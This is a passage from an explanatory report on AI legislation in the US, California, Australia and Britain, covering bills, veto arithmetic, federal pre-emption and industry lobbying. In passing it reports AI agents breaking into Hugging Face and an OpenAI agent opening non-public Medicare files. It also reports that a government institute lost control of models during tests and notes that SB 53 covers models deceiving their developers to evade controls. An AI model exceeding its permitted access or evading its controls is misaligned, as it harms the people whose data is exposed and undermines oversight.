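California has since added SB 813 and AB 1405, which legislators introduced in February 2025. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would check the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 as a plan for a public register of AI auditors. Under California's usual schedule, both would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless their texts set a later date. Because the bills predate the summer's news, it cannot have prompted them, though it may have helped them pass their final votes.

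An existing law can also fail to cover the incidents that make people want one. SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face hurt nobody. The law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, but exempts tests designed to bring out that behaviour. A developer could dispute whether a cybersecurity test that went wrong meets that definition. Whether the public hears of a break-in depends more on the wording of such definitions than on the size of the majority that favours disclosure.

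### Responses in Australia and Britain

After Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public Medicare files, an Australian parliamentary hearing examined the breach. A hearing can obtain public answers that a company would rather give in private, but it cannot require safety tests or stop a model from running. Such scrutiny falls short of oversight unless Parliament follows it with a law.

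In Britain, Alex Sobel's bill would ban superintelligence. Bills from members outside the government seldom become law unless ministers give them time in Parliament. More often they put pressure on ministers. The bill also addresses a danger well beyond any of the incidents. The government had a more immediate problem because its own institute had lost control of models during tests, and a ban on future systems would not by itself make those tests safer.

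Among large jurisdictions, only the European Union's regulator gained new powers over frontier developers that summer, but the AI Act had set the date for this change two years earlier.

### What stands between opinion and federal law

Trump has said that existing powers over the companies are adequate, and Reuters took this to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules. Congress can override a president's veto only with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. If Democrats had the narrowest possible majorities, 51 senators and 218 representatives, and voted together, they would need nine Republican senators to pass an ordinary bill. To override a veto, they would need 16 Republican senators and 72 Republican representatives.

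Congress rarely overrides vetoes, but it overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill on 1 January 2021, the only time it did so in his first term. AI rules would be more likely to survive a veto as part of a bill like that, which many Republicans want to pass for other reasons.

Congress could instead write a bill that Trump would sign. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. The framework covers children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. A law on those subjects could be popular and useful, yet leave the testing of frontier models as it was in July.

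The second obstacle is pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would block state laws on AI development for three years, and the Klobuchar draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks. Developers would rather follow one set of rules than 50. Cato adds that a single state's law can become national policy in practice, because a company cannot easily build a different model for each state.

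Pre-emption would require supporters of strong rules to give up existing state laws for a federal law that might be weaker. Cantwell opposes it if the federal standard is too weak, and Roll Call reports that the pre-emption clause has made the FRONTIER Act unpopular with some safety campaigners and Democrats. Purser told the Associated Press that state laws are increasing the pressure on federal lawmakers to step in, but each new state law also gives supporters of strong rules more to lose if Congress sets too weak a standard.

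The effect of industry spending is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how a legislator would have voted without it. Alex Bores lost after an AI super PAC spent millions against him, but Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, won a seat in the House in November. Irreplaceable's campaign has a budget in the millions, while Bernie Sanders has accused AI executives of putting hundreds of millions into super PACs. Companies can also influence a bill without spending on elections. Gold reports that frontier developers, as well as advocacy groups, were giving congressional staff their comments on the Klobuchar draft before the public had seen it. Staff need expertise in AI, and the developers have more of it than almost anyone else.

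Finally, lawmakers have limited time for AI. The new majority won on prices and corruption, and it will have its own bills and investigations to pursue. Lawmakers have not decided whether the Senate should create an AI committee. They move faster when a problem affects what households pay. On 9 November, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres.
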